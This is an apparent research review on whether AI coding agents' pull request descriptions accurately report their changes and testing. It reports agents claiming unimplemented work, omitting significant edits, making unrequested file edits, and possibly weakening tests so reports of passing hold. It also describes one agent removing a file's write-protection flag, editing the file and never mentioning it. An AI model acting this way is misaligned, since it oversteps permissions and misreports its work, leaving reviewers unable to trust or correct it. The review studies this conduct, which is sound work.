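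Even so, Claude's error rate in Leith's project was much higher than the 1.7% figure would suggest. If 1.7% were the share of descriptions with a false claim, each description made five claims, and errors were independent, agents would be wrong about once in 280 claims. In Leith's project, Claude was wrong about once in 18 claims even when it was only reporting or verifying facts, and it was a newer model than any in the curated subset.

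Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of work reports, which is even higher, but their rule was much stricter than the one behind the 1.7%. They counted a report as unfaithful if it contained even one unsupported claim, whereas Gong and colleagues counted partly wrong descriptions as aligned. Yang and colleagues could also check the reports against session records, which AIDev lacks. Pull request descriptions may still be more accurate than work reports, since a developer can correct a description before submitting it, but measuring the difference would require applying the same rule to both.

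## What do inaccurate descriptions get wrong?

Gong and colleagues sorted 432 faulty descriptions by type, and the largest group, 45.4%, claimed changes that the diff did not contain. Most of these came from Copilot, though, and many may be plans for work that it never finished. Faulty descriptions by Codex, Cursor and Devin most often left out a significant change.

### How the researchers sorted the errors

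Annotators labelled 974 descriptions and judged 432 of them partly or wholly misaligned. To sort the misaligned descriptions, Gong and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, draft a list of eight types of error. Two annotators refined the list through discussion and then classified each description by hand.

Three of the eight types cover 86% of the cases. The numbers of cases here follow from the published percentages.

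| Type | What is wrong | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimplemented claim ("phantom changes") | The description mentions a change that the diff does not contain | 45.4% | 196 |
| Omission ("scope understated") | The diff contains a significant change that the description does not mention | 22.0% | 95 |
| Placeholder text | Generic or boilerplate text takes the place of a description | 18.8% | 81 |
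| Five other types | – | 13.8% | 60 |

The five smaller types average only 12 cases each, too few to say much about any of them.

Having a model draft the list of error types saves time, but annotators who start from its categories may see the errors in those terms. The final list has the same number of types as the draft. Gong and colleagues report how well two people agreed on whether a description matched its code, but not on the type of error. Agreement on type would be useful to know because the types overlap. Suppose a title names a new feature, the body reads "I'm starting to work on it" and the diff is empty. One annotator could reasonably call this placeholder text and another an unimplemented claim.

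The shares also seem to count each pull request once. If a description mentions a test that doesn't exist and leaves out a changed setting, only one of the two errors appears in the figures.

These percentages are shares of the faulty descriptions, not of all agent pull requests. The similarity score had flagged most of those descriptions, so the taxonomy is weighted towards the errors that the score can detect.

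### Most unimplemented claims are Copilot's

The most common type of error depends a good deal on the agent and the task.

| Cases | Most common type | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Unimplemented claims | 74.0% |
| Cursor | Omissions | 52.8% |
| OpenAI Codex | Omissions | 41.9% |
| Devin | Omissions | 41.0% |
| Tests | Unimplemented claims | 55% |
| Bug fixes | Unimplemented claims | 53.5% |
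| Refactoring | Omissions | 40.5% |

Placeholder text makes up another 39.8% of Codex's cases. The paper does not report how many of the 432 cases belong to each agent. If each case has one type, Codex must have 93 cases for its percentages for omissions and placeholder text to fit the total of 95 omissions. Of these 93 cases, 39 were omissions and 37 were placeholder text, which leaves at most 17 unimplemented claims.

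The smallest case counts that fit for Cursor and Devin are 36 and 39, which would leave 264 cases for Copilot and Claude Code together. Some larger counts also fit, but they all leave at least 220. If Claude Code has at most 15 of the remaining cases, Copilot accounts for between 150 and 194 of the 196 unimplemented claims.

So the 45.4% largely reflects Copilot in its first months. For Codex, which supplied most of the pull requests in the study, claims of unimplemented changes make up at most 18% of the faulty descriptions.

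The differences between tasks are harder to interpret. Gong and colleagues break down the types of inaccuracy by agent and by task, but not by both together, so the high share for tests could come from Copilot's pull requests. That share is also based on few cases.

### False reports or abandoned drafts?

An unimplemented claim may be an agent's false report of work it didn't do. With Copilot, it may instead be a plan that wasn't carried out, because Copilot opens a draft pull request (one that isn't ready for review yet) before it writes the code.

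At the end of its work, Copilot writes a summary of what it changed, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports pull request templates* (2025). If Copilot stops early, it may never write that summary, and the description will still contain the plan.

Copilot also used the user's prompt as the first title when it opened these pull requests. An annotator who compared the plan or the prompt with the diff of an unfinished pull request would find changes missing, although Copilot had not reported finishing anything.

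Gong and colleagues warn about empty diffs and tell reviewers to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) and "[Failed]". They also tell users to verify that the agent committed its changes. This advice suggests that many of the unimplemented claims they saw came from missing or unfinished work, rather than from false details in finished work.

The score was also bound to flag abandoned drafts. If the plan mentions tests or documentation and the diff is empty, the description completely fails the file-type check and is flagged, whereas a false claim in a finished pull request can easily pass.

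The merge rates also support this interpretation. Developers merged almost none of Copilot's flagged pull requests, but 107 of the 172 from the other agents. If most of Copilot's had been finished work with a faulty description, more of them would probably have been worth merging.

All of this evidence is indirect. Reviewers may have rejected some of Copilot's pull requests because they noticed a false claim. The annotators had a separate type for placeholder text but still classified 74.0% of Copilot's cases as unimplemented claims, so those descriptions presumably named specific changes, as either a plan or a false report would. Copilot may have ticked off steps that it had not completed. In other cases, it may have made a change and then removed it at a reviewer's request without updating the description.

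The paper does not report how many diffs were empty or how many pull requests were still drafts. The best single test would probably be whether Copilot had requested a review, because requesting a review presents the work as finished. A researcher could then check whether each step Copilot had ticked by that point appears in the diff.

Excluding abandoned drafts could change which error is the most common. If 101 of the 196 unimplemented claims came from abandoned drafts, the remaining 95 would equal the number of omissions. Those 101 would be about half to two thirds of Copilot's unimplemented claims, which seems quite possible given the merge figures.

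A reviewer who opens an empty diff sees straight away that the work is missing. A false claim about one test is much easier to miss when the pull request does contain nine other tests, and the score is poor at finding such claims. Many of the unimplemented claims in this collection may therefore be the less harmful kind.

Abandoned drafts can't explain all of the placeholder text, because 37 of the 81 cases came from Codex, which normally writes its code before there is a pull request. Gong and colleagues advise users to avoid template-based prompts, so some of this text may be boilerplate from a template, added to finished work. A reviewer would learn little from such a description but would not be misled about the code.

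### What descriptions leave out

Gong and colleagues do not break omissions down by what was missing. Omissions in refactoring are unsurprising, because a short phrase such as "clean up the parser" can cover renamed functions, moved files and deleted code. If one of those edits also changes what the program does, readers can't tell from the phrase.

Research on over-editing, the tendency to change more than a task requires, suggests what else descriptions might leave out. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's command-line agent with 18 models. The runs came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (500 Python tasks) and DeepSWE (113 longer tasks in five languages). The researchers divided each patch (the agent's final set of changes) into blocks of adjacent changed lines, then undid one block at a time and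 reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

The SWE-bench grading process resets test files, so they could not judge the agents' own tests in this way. They counted test edits together with the unneeded blocks as "extra edits". The mix of test edits and unneeded blocks differed greatly between the two benchmarks.

| Kind of extra edit | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
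|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | Not separately reported |
| Comments and formatting | 5% | Not separately reported |

Few reviewers would object to an extra test that the description didn't mention, but extra code is more of a concern. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in a patch were unneeded. When Goel and colleagues ran the program with and without these blocks on a range of inputs, 89% of the blocks they checked changed its behaviour. For example, a block might raise an error on an input close to the one in the bug report, or suppress an error that the program used to raise. The description "fixes the date parser" could be true and still leave a reviewer unaware of such changes.

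The tests label too much code as unneeded. They also classed 33% of the code blocks in human developers' patches as unneeded, and a stricter check that took the programs' behaviour into account reduced this to 3%. Goel and colleagues did not look at descriptions, and agents may have mentioned many of these edits, so the figures show what an agent could leave out but don't measure how often it does so.

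Data from SWE-bench Verified make it less likely that omissions occur because agents forget to remove their debugging code. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring or reproducing the problem, while 83% were written as part of the fix itself. An agent may treat such a block as part of the fix and therefore not mention it separately.

Agents are not very good at spotting these blocks afterwards. When Goel and colleagues asked agents to audit their own diffs, the agents found 35.5% of the unneeded code, and about a third of the code they flagged was needed. An agent could describe its diff without this skill by listing every change, necessary or not. But in a long diff it has to choose which changes to mention, and it may leave out an edit whose effect it hasn't noticed.

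Another possible cause is that agents may build their descriptions by combining commit messages. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* advises agent builders to go beyond this and describe the full set of changes. If a commit message mentions only three of four edits, a description that relies on it will also miss the fourth.

### Why omissions are harder to detect

A reviewer can check a claim about a README against the list of changed files, but to find an omission they have to read the whole diff and decide which changes matter. This takes longest in large pull requests, which also have the most changes that a description could omit.

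Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark by altering the messages of real commits according to rules, which produced seven types of inconsistency. Because they introduced the errors themselves, they avoided the difficulty of identifying what was wrong with each message.

The similarity score that selected most of the 432 cases is poor at finding omissions. Its file-type check covers only the file types that the description mentions, so leaving out a test file doesn't lower the score on that check. An omission can lower the score only by making the description too short for the amount of changed code, and length alone can't trigger a flag.

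Omissions therefore probably make up more than 22.0% of all faulty descriptions. Devin's results fit this. The score flagged only 11 of its pull requests, but a share of 41.0% is only possible with at least 39 faulty ones, so the annotators must have found at least 28 that the score had passed. Omissions were the most common problem in that group. The numbers are small, though, and Devin may differ from the other agents.

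### Do agents mention changes that nobody requested?

A reviewer most needs a description when the agent has gone beyond its task, because the request gives no reason to expect the extra change. Such changes can be large. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, on projects where the instructions for coding agents, kept in a file called AGENTS.md, no longer matched the code. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the file. It removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files in these runs, and the project's original tests failed afterwards in 17 of the 20.

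When the researchers then added one sentence to the agents' instructions, Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing code, and both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. Agents can evidently report such conflicts reliably when given the right instructions, but this result doesn't show how often they do so without them.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) provides the closest measurement. Lim and Neo took 100 real Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat, cut each one off partway through, and had three other models (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro) continue the work, for a total of 900 runs. A fourth model played the user and supplied the results of the agent's commands. It steered each run towards one of three situations: the user only asked questions, the agent's login failed and it could find a colleague's,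 or the file the agent had to edit was read-only.

In the first situation, Kimi K3 made unrequested file edits in 31 of 100 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of these edits affected only comments or documents, and for this reason a person who checked ten of the runs disagreed with the automated judge about three.

An agent can make an edit that the user didn't request and still report it accurately. For example, when a user asked DeepSeek V4 Pro how feasible a change would be, it made the change and replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

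Lim and Neo do not report how often the agents failed to disclose what they had done. They do give each run an overall overeagerness score from 1 to 10, which is higher when the agent doesn't disclose its actions. The averages were low, at 1.53 for Kimi K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and about 70% of the runs scored the minimum of 1.

These figures give a rough upper limit on how often agents exceeded their instructions without mentioning it. The automated judge rated how far the agent had exceeded its instructions and, separately, how serious the consequences were. On the first scale, a small unmentioned change gets a 4 and a substantial one gets a 6. The paper does not make entirely clear whether the published score is the rating on this scale. If it is, and if the 30% of runs above the minimum all scored at least 2, the overall average of 1.47 means that at most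 about 9% of runs scored 4 or more, and at most about 4% scored 6 or more.

By this judge's standards, silent extra changes were uncommon, even in situations that Lim and Neo designed to tempt the agents. But the judge could lower a score if the user's instructions were permissive, and the judge came from the same model family as one of the agents. The runs were also short, with at most three exchanges after the cut, so the agents had less opportunity to accumulate changes than in a long session. Lim and Neo looked at everything the agent told the user, which may include details that would never appear in a pull request's description.

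In one of the more serious cases, a run in the third situation, GPT-5.6 Terra tried to edit a file called `types.ts`, but the file was read-only. It tried to restore write permission and failed, found that someone had set a flag to protect the file, removed the flag and made the edit. It did not restore the flag or mention removing it in the sixty messages that followed. A pull request from this session would have shown the edit but not the flag's removal, because Git does not record that kind of flag.

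## When a description says the change was tested, can that be confirmed?

A claim that a change was tested can usually be confirmed only in part. The diff shows whether the agent added tests, but not whether it ran them, and tests can pass without ever reaching the changed code. Researchers have mostly studied the tests themselves, which shows how much assurance a true claim provides. Nobody appears to have counted how often agents make false claims about testing in their pull requests.

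### What "tested" can mean

A description that calls a change "tested" may mean that the agent wrote new tests, that it ran some tests, that the tests passed, or that they cover (execute) the changed lines. Some of these can be true without the others. For example, an agent might write a test and never run it, or a project's whole test suite might pass without executing the new code.

| Claim | Evidence that would confirm it | Is it in the diff? |
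|---|---|---|
| The agent added tests | A new test | Yes |
| The agent ran tests | A session record or CI log with the command | No |
| The tests passed | The result of the run, which tests it included and which commit it used | No |
| The tests cover the change | A coverage report, which lists the lines that a test run executed | No, though a reader can often make a good guess |

Coverage is a weak standard, because a test can execute a line without checking what the line does. A reader may take "tested" to mean that a test would fail if the change were wrong, but none of the four claims implies that.

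Vague claims about testing are harder to check. "Tested locally" is true if the agent ran a single command on its own machine, so hardly any evidence could contradict it.

### The missing count

Even the most relevant studies do not count false test claims. Gong and colleagues gave a lower score to descriptions that mention tests when no test file changed, but they do not report how many there were. Watanabe and colleagues measured only the form of the descriptions. In their study of performance work, Peng and colleagues treated an explicit claim of testing as evidence that the testing took place, though they acknowledge that such a claim may be incomplete or inaccurate, particularly if a model wrote it.

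A side result in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often titles about tests match the changes. The study identified test files by name in AIDev's curated subset and used the dataset's title-based task labels. Among pull requests labeled "test", the share that changed no test file was 6% for Codex, 16% for Cursor, and 26% for both Copilot and Devin. Claude Code's share was 33%, but of only about five pull requests. Overall, roughly 190 of 2,200 pull requests labeled "test", or 8%, changed no test file.

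Haque and colleagues examined a sample of these mismatches. About a third of the pull requests changed no files, and another third changed only configuration or documentation. The rest contained test code that the search by file name had missed. So perhaps 5% of the pull requests whose titles were about tests contained no test code. Some of these have innocent explanations, since a configuration change can be the right way to repair a test run, and an empty pull request may be an abandoned draft.

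Gong and colleagues' score flagged only 1.0% of test pull requests, so it evidently missed most of the mismatches, perhaps because the descriptions also mentioned a kind of file that the agent changed. Neither figure covers the more worrying case, where a sentence about new tests appears in the body of a pull request that is mainly about something else.

### How often do agents include tests?

Haque and colleagues found that the share of agent pull requests that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the rise came from Codex. The January pull requests were all Devin's, and Devin's rate was only 34% in July. Codex started at 31% in May and reached 58% in July, when it supplied more than two thirds of the pull requests. Without Codex, the July rate would be about 38%.

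These figures include pull requests that only changed documentation, which seldom need tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) excludes those. It covers 4,387 agent pull requests in AIDev, all from July 2025 or earlier, that changed Java or Python code outside the test files. Of these, 2,176 (49.6%) also changed tests.

The other 2,211 are a good place to look for false claims. If any of their descriptions mention new tests, that claim is almost certainly wrong, and a text search followed by some reading would find it. Many of the descriptions may not mention tests, or may state that there are none, and those are accurate.

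A pull request can also change tests without adding any. Dipongkor and colleagues found 2,671 pull requests with test changes, and in 688 of them, about a quarter, the agent only edited or removed existing tests. A description that said "added tests" would be false for all 688, but a check that only looks for a test file in the diff would accept it.

Whether a description matches the tests also depends on when each was written. For 24% of Devin's closed pull requests with tests, the first test file was added after the pull request opened, compared with 2% for Codex. A description written at opening could have mentioned those tests only as a plan. In 59% of Devin's cases, later commits also revised test files from the original submission, so a description that was accurate at first may no longer match the tests. Haque and colleagues found that in 99% of Copilot's pull requests with tests,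 the commits present at opening changed no files. However, 96% of these pull requests record when Copilot or a developer asked for a review or marked the work as ready, which is a fairer point at which to compare the description with the tests.

The newest figures come from *Testing with Coding Agents*, which covers merged Java pull requests from January 2025 to April 2026. Overall, 60.1% of the agent-assisted pull requests changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the others. But agents did more of their work in projects where people test less. For changes of the same size within a typical project, the shares were 55.0% for agent-assisted pull requests and 45.8% for the others. Agents therefore seem, if anything, more likely than people to have some tests to report.

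### Did the tests run, and did they pass?

For someone outside the project, CI is usually the best evidence of whether a change was tested. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) collected the results of automated checks for 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, and counted CI as successful only if every check succeeded. This is a reasonable summary of CI, but a poor way to test the claim "all tests pass". Every test may have passed even if CI failed, because the failing check may concern formatting. And if a project's CI only builds the software, every check can succeed without running any tests. To confirm the claim, someone has to open the log and find the tests.

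*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined CI failures in the curated subset and found that most merged pull requests had few or none, while unmerged ones had more. So if a merged pull request's description reports passing tests, the CI results will probably be consistent with it. If there are many false reports, they are more likely to be in unmerged pull requests. Both studies compared CI results between groups of pull requests, but neither appears to have checked the descriptions against those results.

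An agent can also make a report of passing tests true by weakening the tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* measured the most blatant version, in which an existing test loses its last explicit check. This happened to 458 (0.79%) of the test methods modified in agent-assisted pull requests and 1,658 (0.49%) of those modified in other pull requests. A few projects account for most of the cases, and some may be harmless, because a developer can move a check into a shared helper method. The researchers conclude that their data do not show whether agents weaken tests more often than people do. They also did not measure subtler changes, such as an agent replacing the expected value with whatever the program now returns. Reviewers can see in the diff whether an agent edited existing tests, and if it did, "all tests pass" is worth checking more closely.

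### Do the tests reach the changed code?

Dipongkor and colleagues ran the projects' test suites on 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones, and recorded which of the agents' new lines the tests executed. If the agent had changed any tests, the researchers ran the suite again without those changes to measure how much coverage those changes added.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
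| New lines that existing tests executed, all pull requests | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Average coverage without the agent's test changes, pull requests with tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Average coverage with the agent's test changes, same pull requests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests in which the agent's test changes raised coverage | 23 of 64 (35.9%) | 136 of 605 (22.5%) |

In 1,079 of the Python pull requests (64.8%), existing tests executed none of the changed lines. For these, "all existing tests pass" would be almost no evidence that the change works, because the tests would have passed whatever the agent had written, unless it made an error that stopped a file from loading.

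In Java, the low share of pull requests with a coverage gain can be explained by existing tests. In 42.2% of the Java pull requests with test changes, these already executed every changed line, so the agent's tests could not increase coverage of the change. The same was true of only 8% of the Python pull requests without a gain. About three quarters of the Python pull requests without a gain contained new tests that executed no changed line the old tests had missed. In these pull requests, about 350 of the 605 Python ones with test changes, a description that said "added tests" would be true even though the tests did not increase coverage of the change.

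Agents' tests raised coverage most for new features, by 47.3 percentage points in Java (in just 17 pull requests) and 13.0 points in Python. In blocks that catch errors, 81.0% of the new Python lines and 86.0% of the new Java lines never ran during testing, although there were only 43 such lines in Java. If a description says "handles invalid files gracefully, with tests", the tests may well use only valid files.

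These results come only from merged pull requests in the 10 Java and 34 Python repositories that the researchers managed to build, and the Java repositories were smaller than average. Some of the Python zeros could be artefacts, since a test that is skipped when a database or password is missing executes nothing.

Poor coverage also may not be specific to agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* ran the test suites before and after 3,619 pull requests in 95 repositories and detected no difference in how well agent-assisted and other pull requests covered the production code they changed. Among pull requests that changed only tests, the agent-assisted ones covered 11.1 percentage points less of the classes they exercised, but that estimate depends on 11 repositories.

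### What do the tests check?

A test normally ends with an assertion, which compares the program's result with the expected one and fails if they differ. A test without an assertion still makes the claim "added unit tests" true, but it fails only if the program crashes or raises an error.

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, looked for assertions in the curated subset. They grouped each pull request's changes by test file, which gave 86,156 sets of changes, and searched the added lines for the assertion commands of common testing tools. They counted an assertion as strong if it compared a value or tested for a particular error, type or member of a collection. They counted it as weak if it only checked that something exists or is true, that the program called a certain function, or that the program's output matches a saved copy. By this measure, 80.2% of the sets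 had only weak assertions or none.

That figure probably makes the tests look worse than they are. The search covered only added lines, so an edit to the set-up of a test that already had ten good assertions would count as having no check. New test files give a fairer picture because the whole file is in the diff. The share of these with a strong check ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code, though some of that gap may come from differences in projects and languages. The purpose of the pull request made surprisingly little difference. Across all test changes, 24.9% had strong checks when the task was mainly about tests, compared with 25.6% for bug fixes and 18.2% for features.

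The method also undervalues tests that check for a crash. In the invented pull request from the first section, a test could give the parser a list with an empty row and assert nothing. If the old parser crashed on such a list, the test would fail on the old code and pass on the new code. Banik and colleagues note that their categories do not capture such tests.

Two other studies report much milder results. *Testing with Coding Agents* analysed whole test methods and counted any explicit check, weak or strong. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) looked at individual assertions and used a definition of "weak" close to the one in *All Smoke, No Alarm*. Its researchers expected a clear gap between agents and people but did not find one.

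| Study | What it counted | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banik and colleagues | Test-file changes with only weak checks or none | 80.2% | – |
| *Testing with Coding Agents* | New Java test methods with no explicit check | 6.4% | 10.6% |
| *Beyond Test Presence* | Assertions that are weak | about 14% | 11.9% |

The percentages have different denominators, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the 18% for Codex's new files is hard to reconcile with the other two rows. Codex may have improved after its first weeks, and *Testing with Coding Agents* includes only merged Java pull requests. The search may also have missed assertions that a full analysis of the code would find. The Java figures are more reliable on whether a test checks anything at all, because they come from complete tests. They suggest that tests that check nothing are fairly uncommon. No study in the table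 shows whether the checks are the right ones.

A test can also skip the code it appears to test if it uses mocks, which are simple stand-ins for real parts of the program. Mocks are often useful, for example to avoid charging a real credit card. But if an agent mocks the function it just changed, the test will pass even if the function is broken. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in TypeScript, JavaScript and Python projects, and found that agents were more likely than other authors to add mocks to tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* detected no such difference in Java, although its estimate is imprecise. Neither result shows how many of the mocks were inappropriate.

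### Can a model judge the evidence by reading?

Having a language model read a pull request and judge how well its author checked the change would take less work than running test suites. Dautovi and Wu built a tool called VeeReview to do this. They paired agent pull requests with human ones from the same repository, created within 90 days of them and as similar in size as possible, which gave 1,454 pairs from 741 repositories.

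The tool evaluates each pull request on four questions. For three of them, a language model examines the description, the diff, the reviews and any linked issue for evidence of suitable checking. The remaining question is whether a test accompanies changed program code. The tool uses a fixed rule for this, the search for test files described in the first section, so the wording of the description doesn't affect the result.

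| Question | Who decides | Agents' lead, in percentage points | Lead after adjustment | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there evidence that the change meets its stated requirement? | Model | 16.8 | 6.8 | 4% |
| Do tests exercise a system-level change from end to end? | Model | 18.0 | 10.7 | 32% |
| Do tests exercise a changed interface? | Model | 16.3 | 10.8 | 60% |
| Is there a test for changed program code? | Rule | 6.1 | −1.2 | 44% |

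After adjustment for pull request size, links to issues and whether the pull request contained tests, there was no clear difference on the rule's measure (95% interval −3.9 to 2.4 points). Adjusting for tests removes part of what the rule measures, so Dautovi and Wu repeated the analysis without that factor. The agents then led by 3.1 points, but the interval still included zero.

Agents' lead over people was thus much larger by the model's judgments than by the rule. One possible reason is that agents' pull requests contain more for a model to cite. Agents linked an issue in 29.7% of these pull requests and people in 11.6%. The tool also rejected the model's claims about human pull requests about twice as often as its claims about agents' pull requests, because it could not find the evidence the model had cited. But the model and the rule measured different things, and agents may have done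 more of the checking that the rule can't detect. A better test would be to have the same model judge the same pull requests with the descriptions removed.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the tool failed its own accuracy test. Dautovi and Wu had decided in advance that, on every question, the tool must agree at least 80% of the time with the labels that two people gave to 25 pull requests. It fell far short on every question, and even the rule agreed only 44% of the time. The two people also agreed with each other far less than required, with a kappa of 0.154 instead of at least 0.61, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement was the tool's fault. On identical reruns, the model's verdicts changed in 26% to 39% of cases, depending on the question. The rule's verdicts never changed, though they could still be wrong.

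The errors could account for the agents' entire lead. The tool failed to credit human pull requests more often than agents' when judged by the final labels, which the two people settled on together with the tool's developer. That bias would add about 20 points to the agents' lead, more than the largest gap in the table, but it disappears when the tool is judged by one person's original labels. The 16 to 18 points are therefore weak evidence that agents check their work more thoroughly. The low agreement also suggests that even people struggle to judge from a pull request whether its author checked the change properly. It is much easier to tell whether the diff contains a new test.

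Dautovi and Wu also examined statements that VeeReview's own model wrote to explain its verdicts. These statements are not evidence about agents' descriptions, but they bear on how to check those descriptions. Of 77 statements that no test had been added, 21 were wrong because the diff contained a test file. Dautovi and Wu also found 147 statements that mentioned CI, 56 of them about pull requests whose CI had passed, but did not determine how many of those were wrong. The model made the 21 errors about test files even though it had been given the correct information. Anyone who uses a model to look for false test claims should therefore use a simple search of the diff to check whether it contains a test file.

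## When a description says a bug is fixed or code is faster, what supports it?

A pull request usually contains little evidence that a bug is fixed or that code is faster. The diff shows an attempt, a merge shows that someone accepted it, and an agent's own tests can pass even when its fix has failed. The best evidence comes from running the code again. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for a small number of agents' performance changes and found that 18 of 30 merged changes delivered the promised improvement, as did 6 of 23 rejected changes, which were judged by a different rule. The evidence for bug fixes is less direct.

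### Why a merge or a rejection settles little

Sometimes the diff shows that a change doesn't work, though a broken change can also look plausible there, like the upload fix in the first section's example. Qi and colleagues describe a 19-line change that Codex made to wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio. The change was supposed to store a sound's frequency data so that zooming in would not recompute it. But the new code checks the audio against a stored field that it never fills, so the program still repeats the calculation. The project's owner opened the pull request and merged it four minutes later without a comment.

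Merging also depends on the project. Among the performance changes that Qi and colleagues studied, developers merged 33% in repositories that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests, and 84% in repositories that had merged more than 90%. The researchers detected no link between merging and whether the agent had changed tests. Rejections are hardly more informative, since developers gave no reason for 61% of them.

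*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to look for new problems in 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. This method can show that a change introduced a new fault, but not that it fixed the original bug.

### Merged changes that needed another fix

*Who Finishes the Job?* followed merged pull requests for 30 days to see whether a later one had to repair them. It covered five agents in popular repositories from December 2024 to July 2025 and compared them with people working in the same repositories. A later pull request counted as a possible repair if its task label was "fix" and it changed at least one of the same files, excluding routine files such as lockfiles. A language model then confirmed or rejected each possible repair. A researcher checked 60 of the confirmed repairs and found that the model had classified 54 correctly.

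Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a possible repair and 4.5% had a confirmed one. The confirmed rate ranged from 3.2% for Claude Code (only two cases) to 5.5% for Codex.

The comparison with people covers a shorter period, ending on 28 June 2025, for which the researchers had data on both groups. In that period, 74 of 2,012 agent pull requests (3.68%) needed a confirmed repair, compared with 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.34%). Within the 218 repositories that had both kinds, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents' merged work therefore seems to need repair more often, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

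These rates are minimums because the method misses repairs that took longer than 30 days, changed only other files or had a different task label. It also can't detect faults that nobody noticed.

A bigger problem for judging descriptions is that the 4.5% does not measure how often claims such as "fixes the crash" were false. The study includes new features and other kinds of work, and a repair may correct a new bug instead of the one the agent claimed to have fixed.

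Part of the gap between agents and people may also come from how readily developers make repairs. The same agent wrote 69.6% of the confirmed repairs to agents' work. If asking an agent for a small repair takes less effort than writing one, developers who use agents may repair faults that others would leave for later. The study can't separate this effect from a real difference in quality.

Within a repository, an agent pull request with ten times as many commits as another of similar size had 6.1 times the odds of needing a confirmed repair. A fix with many commits is probably worth testing again, regardless of its description.

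### Why developers reject agents' fixes

Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, studied fixes that developers did not merge. They used AIDev's curated subset, which ends in July 2025, and left out Codex because they could not reliably tell what it had contributed. Of the 3,225 fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, 1,497 (46.41%) were rejected.

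The researchers then read the discussions of 306 rejected fixes, chosen at random, and identified 14 reasons for rejection. The table regroups those reasons to separate fixes that did not work from fixes rejected for other reasons.

| Why the pull request closed | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The fix was wrong, incomplete or broke something else | 20 | 6.5% |
| CI failed | 21 | 6.9% |
| Another pull request or approach replaced it | 26 | 8.5% |
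| The agent failed, hit a usage limit or made no commits | 26 | 8.5% |
| Nobody acted on it for a set period | 53 | 17.3% |
| Other known reasons, such as low priority | 9 | 2.9% |
| No clear reason | 151 | 49.3% |

Only 20 of the 306 discussions clearly show a fix that didn't work. Including the CI failures could raise this to 41, or 13%, but some of those failures came from problems with the testing infrastructure. Among the 155 cases with a known reason, the share is between 13% and 26%. The rejection rate of 46.41% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents' fixes fail, though many failures could still be among the 151 unexplained cases.

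The groups also differ in whether the description could be true. A fix that was rejected in favor of a duplicate may have worked, in which case "fixes the crash" was true. A pull request with no commits can't have fixed anything. Abujadallah and colleagues don't count pull requests without commits separately from other agent failures, but the median amount of changed code among the 26 agent failures was zero, so at least half contained no change. As an example of an incorrect fix, they quote a developer's comment that "this PR is not doing what it says".

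The labels are only moderately reliable. Two of the researchers disagreed on 93 of the 306 cases, and a third had to help settle them. The broad pattern has some outside support. *Who Finishes the Job?* reports that another study, *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), found that the most common reasons these pull requests weren't merged were failing tests and an earlier pull request that had already solved the problem.

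### Passing tests and failed work

An agent can truthfully report that its tests passed even though it failed the task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how often this happens with ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Researchers turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent worked through each chain, starting a new conversation for every request but building on the code it had already written. It could run any tests it could see and any it wrote, and it submitted its work when it believed the request was complete. Hidden tests from the original developers' work then showed whether the agent was right.

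The agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. About one submission in twelve failed, and 59% of these failures came after local tests had passed. That share ranged from 47% to 77% across models.

Submissions that followed a passing run failed only slightly less often than the others. Their failure rate was 8.3%, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Since 59% of submissions followed a passing run, these rates imply that the rest failed about 9% of the time.

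This is probably because agents test what they wrote rather than what the request asked for. If an agent misunderstands the request, its code and tests can contain the same mistake. Its tests may also be too narrow to detect damage elsewhere. In 44% of the chains that went wrong, the first failure involved breaking something that previously worked.

In cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, GPT-5.6 had added three decorators, which are labels placed above a function to give it extra behaviour. Each one could register a command on its own. The next request asked for the three to work together on one function. GPT-5.6 rewrote two of them so that they could no longer register a command alone, and reported that "all 41 application tests pass". Those tests did pass, but two hidden tests for the earlier behaviour failed. Five of the other nine models passed the same request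 on their first attempt.

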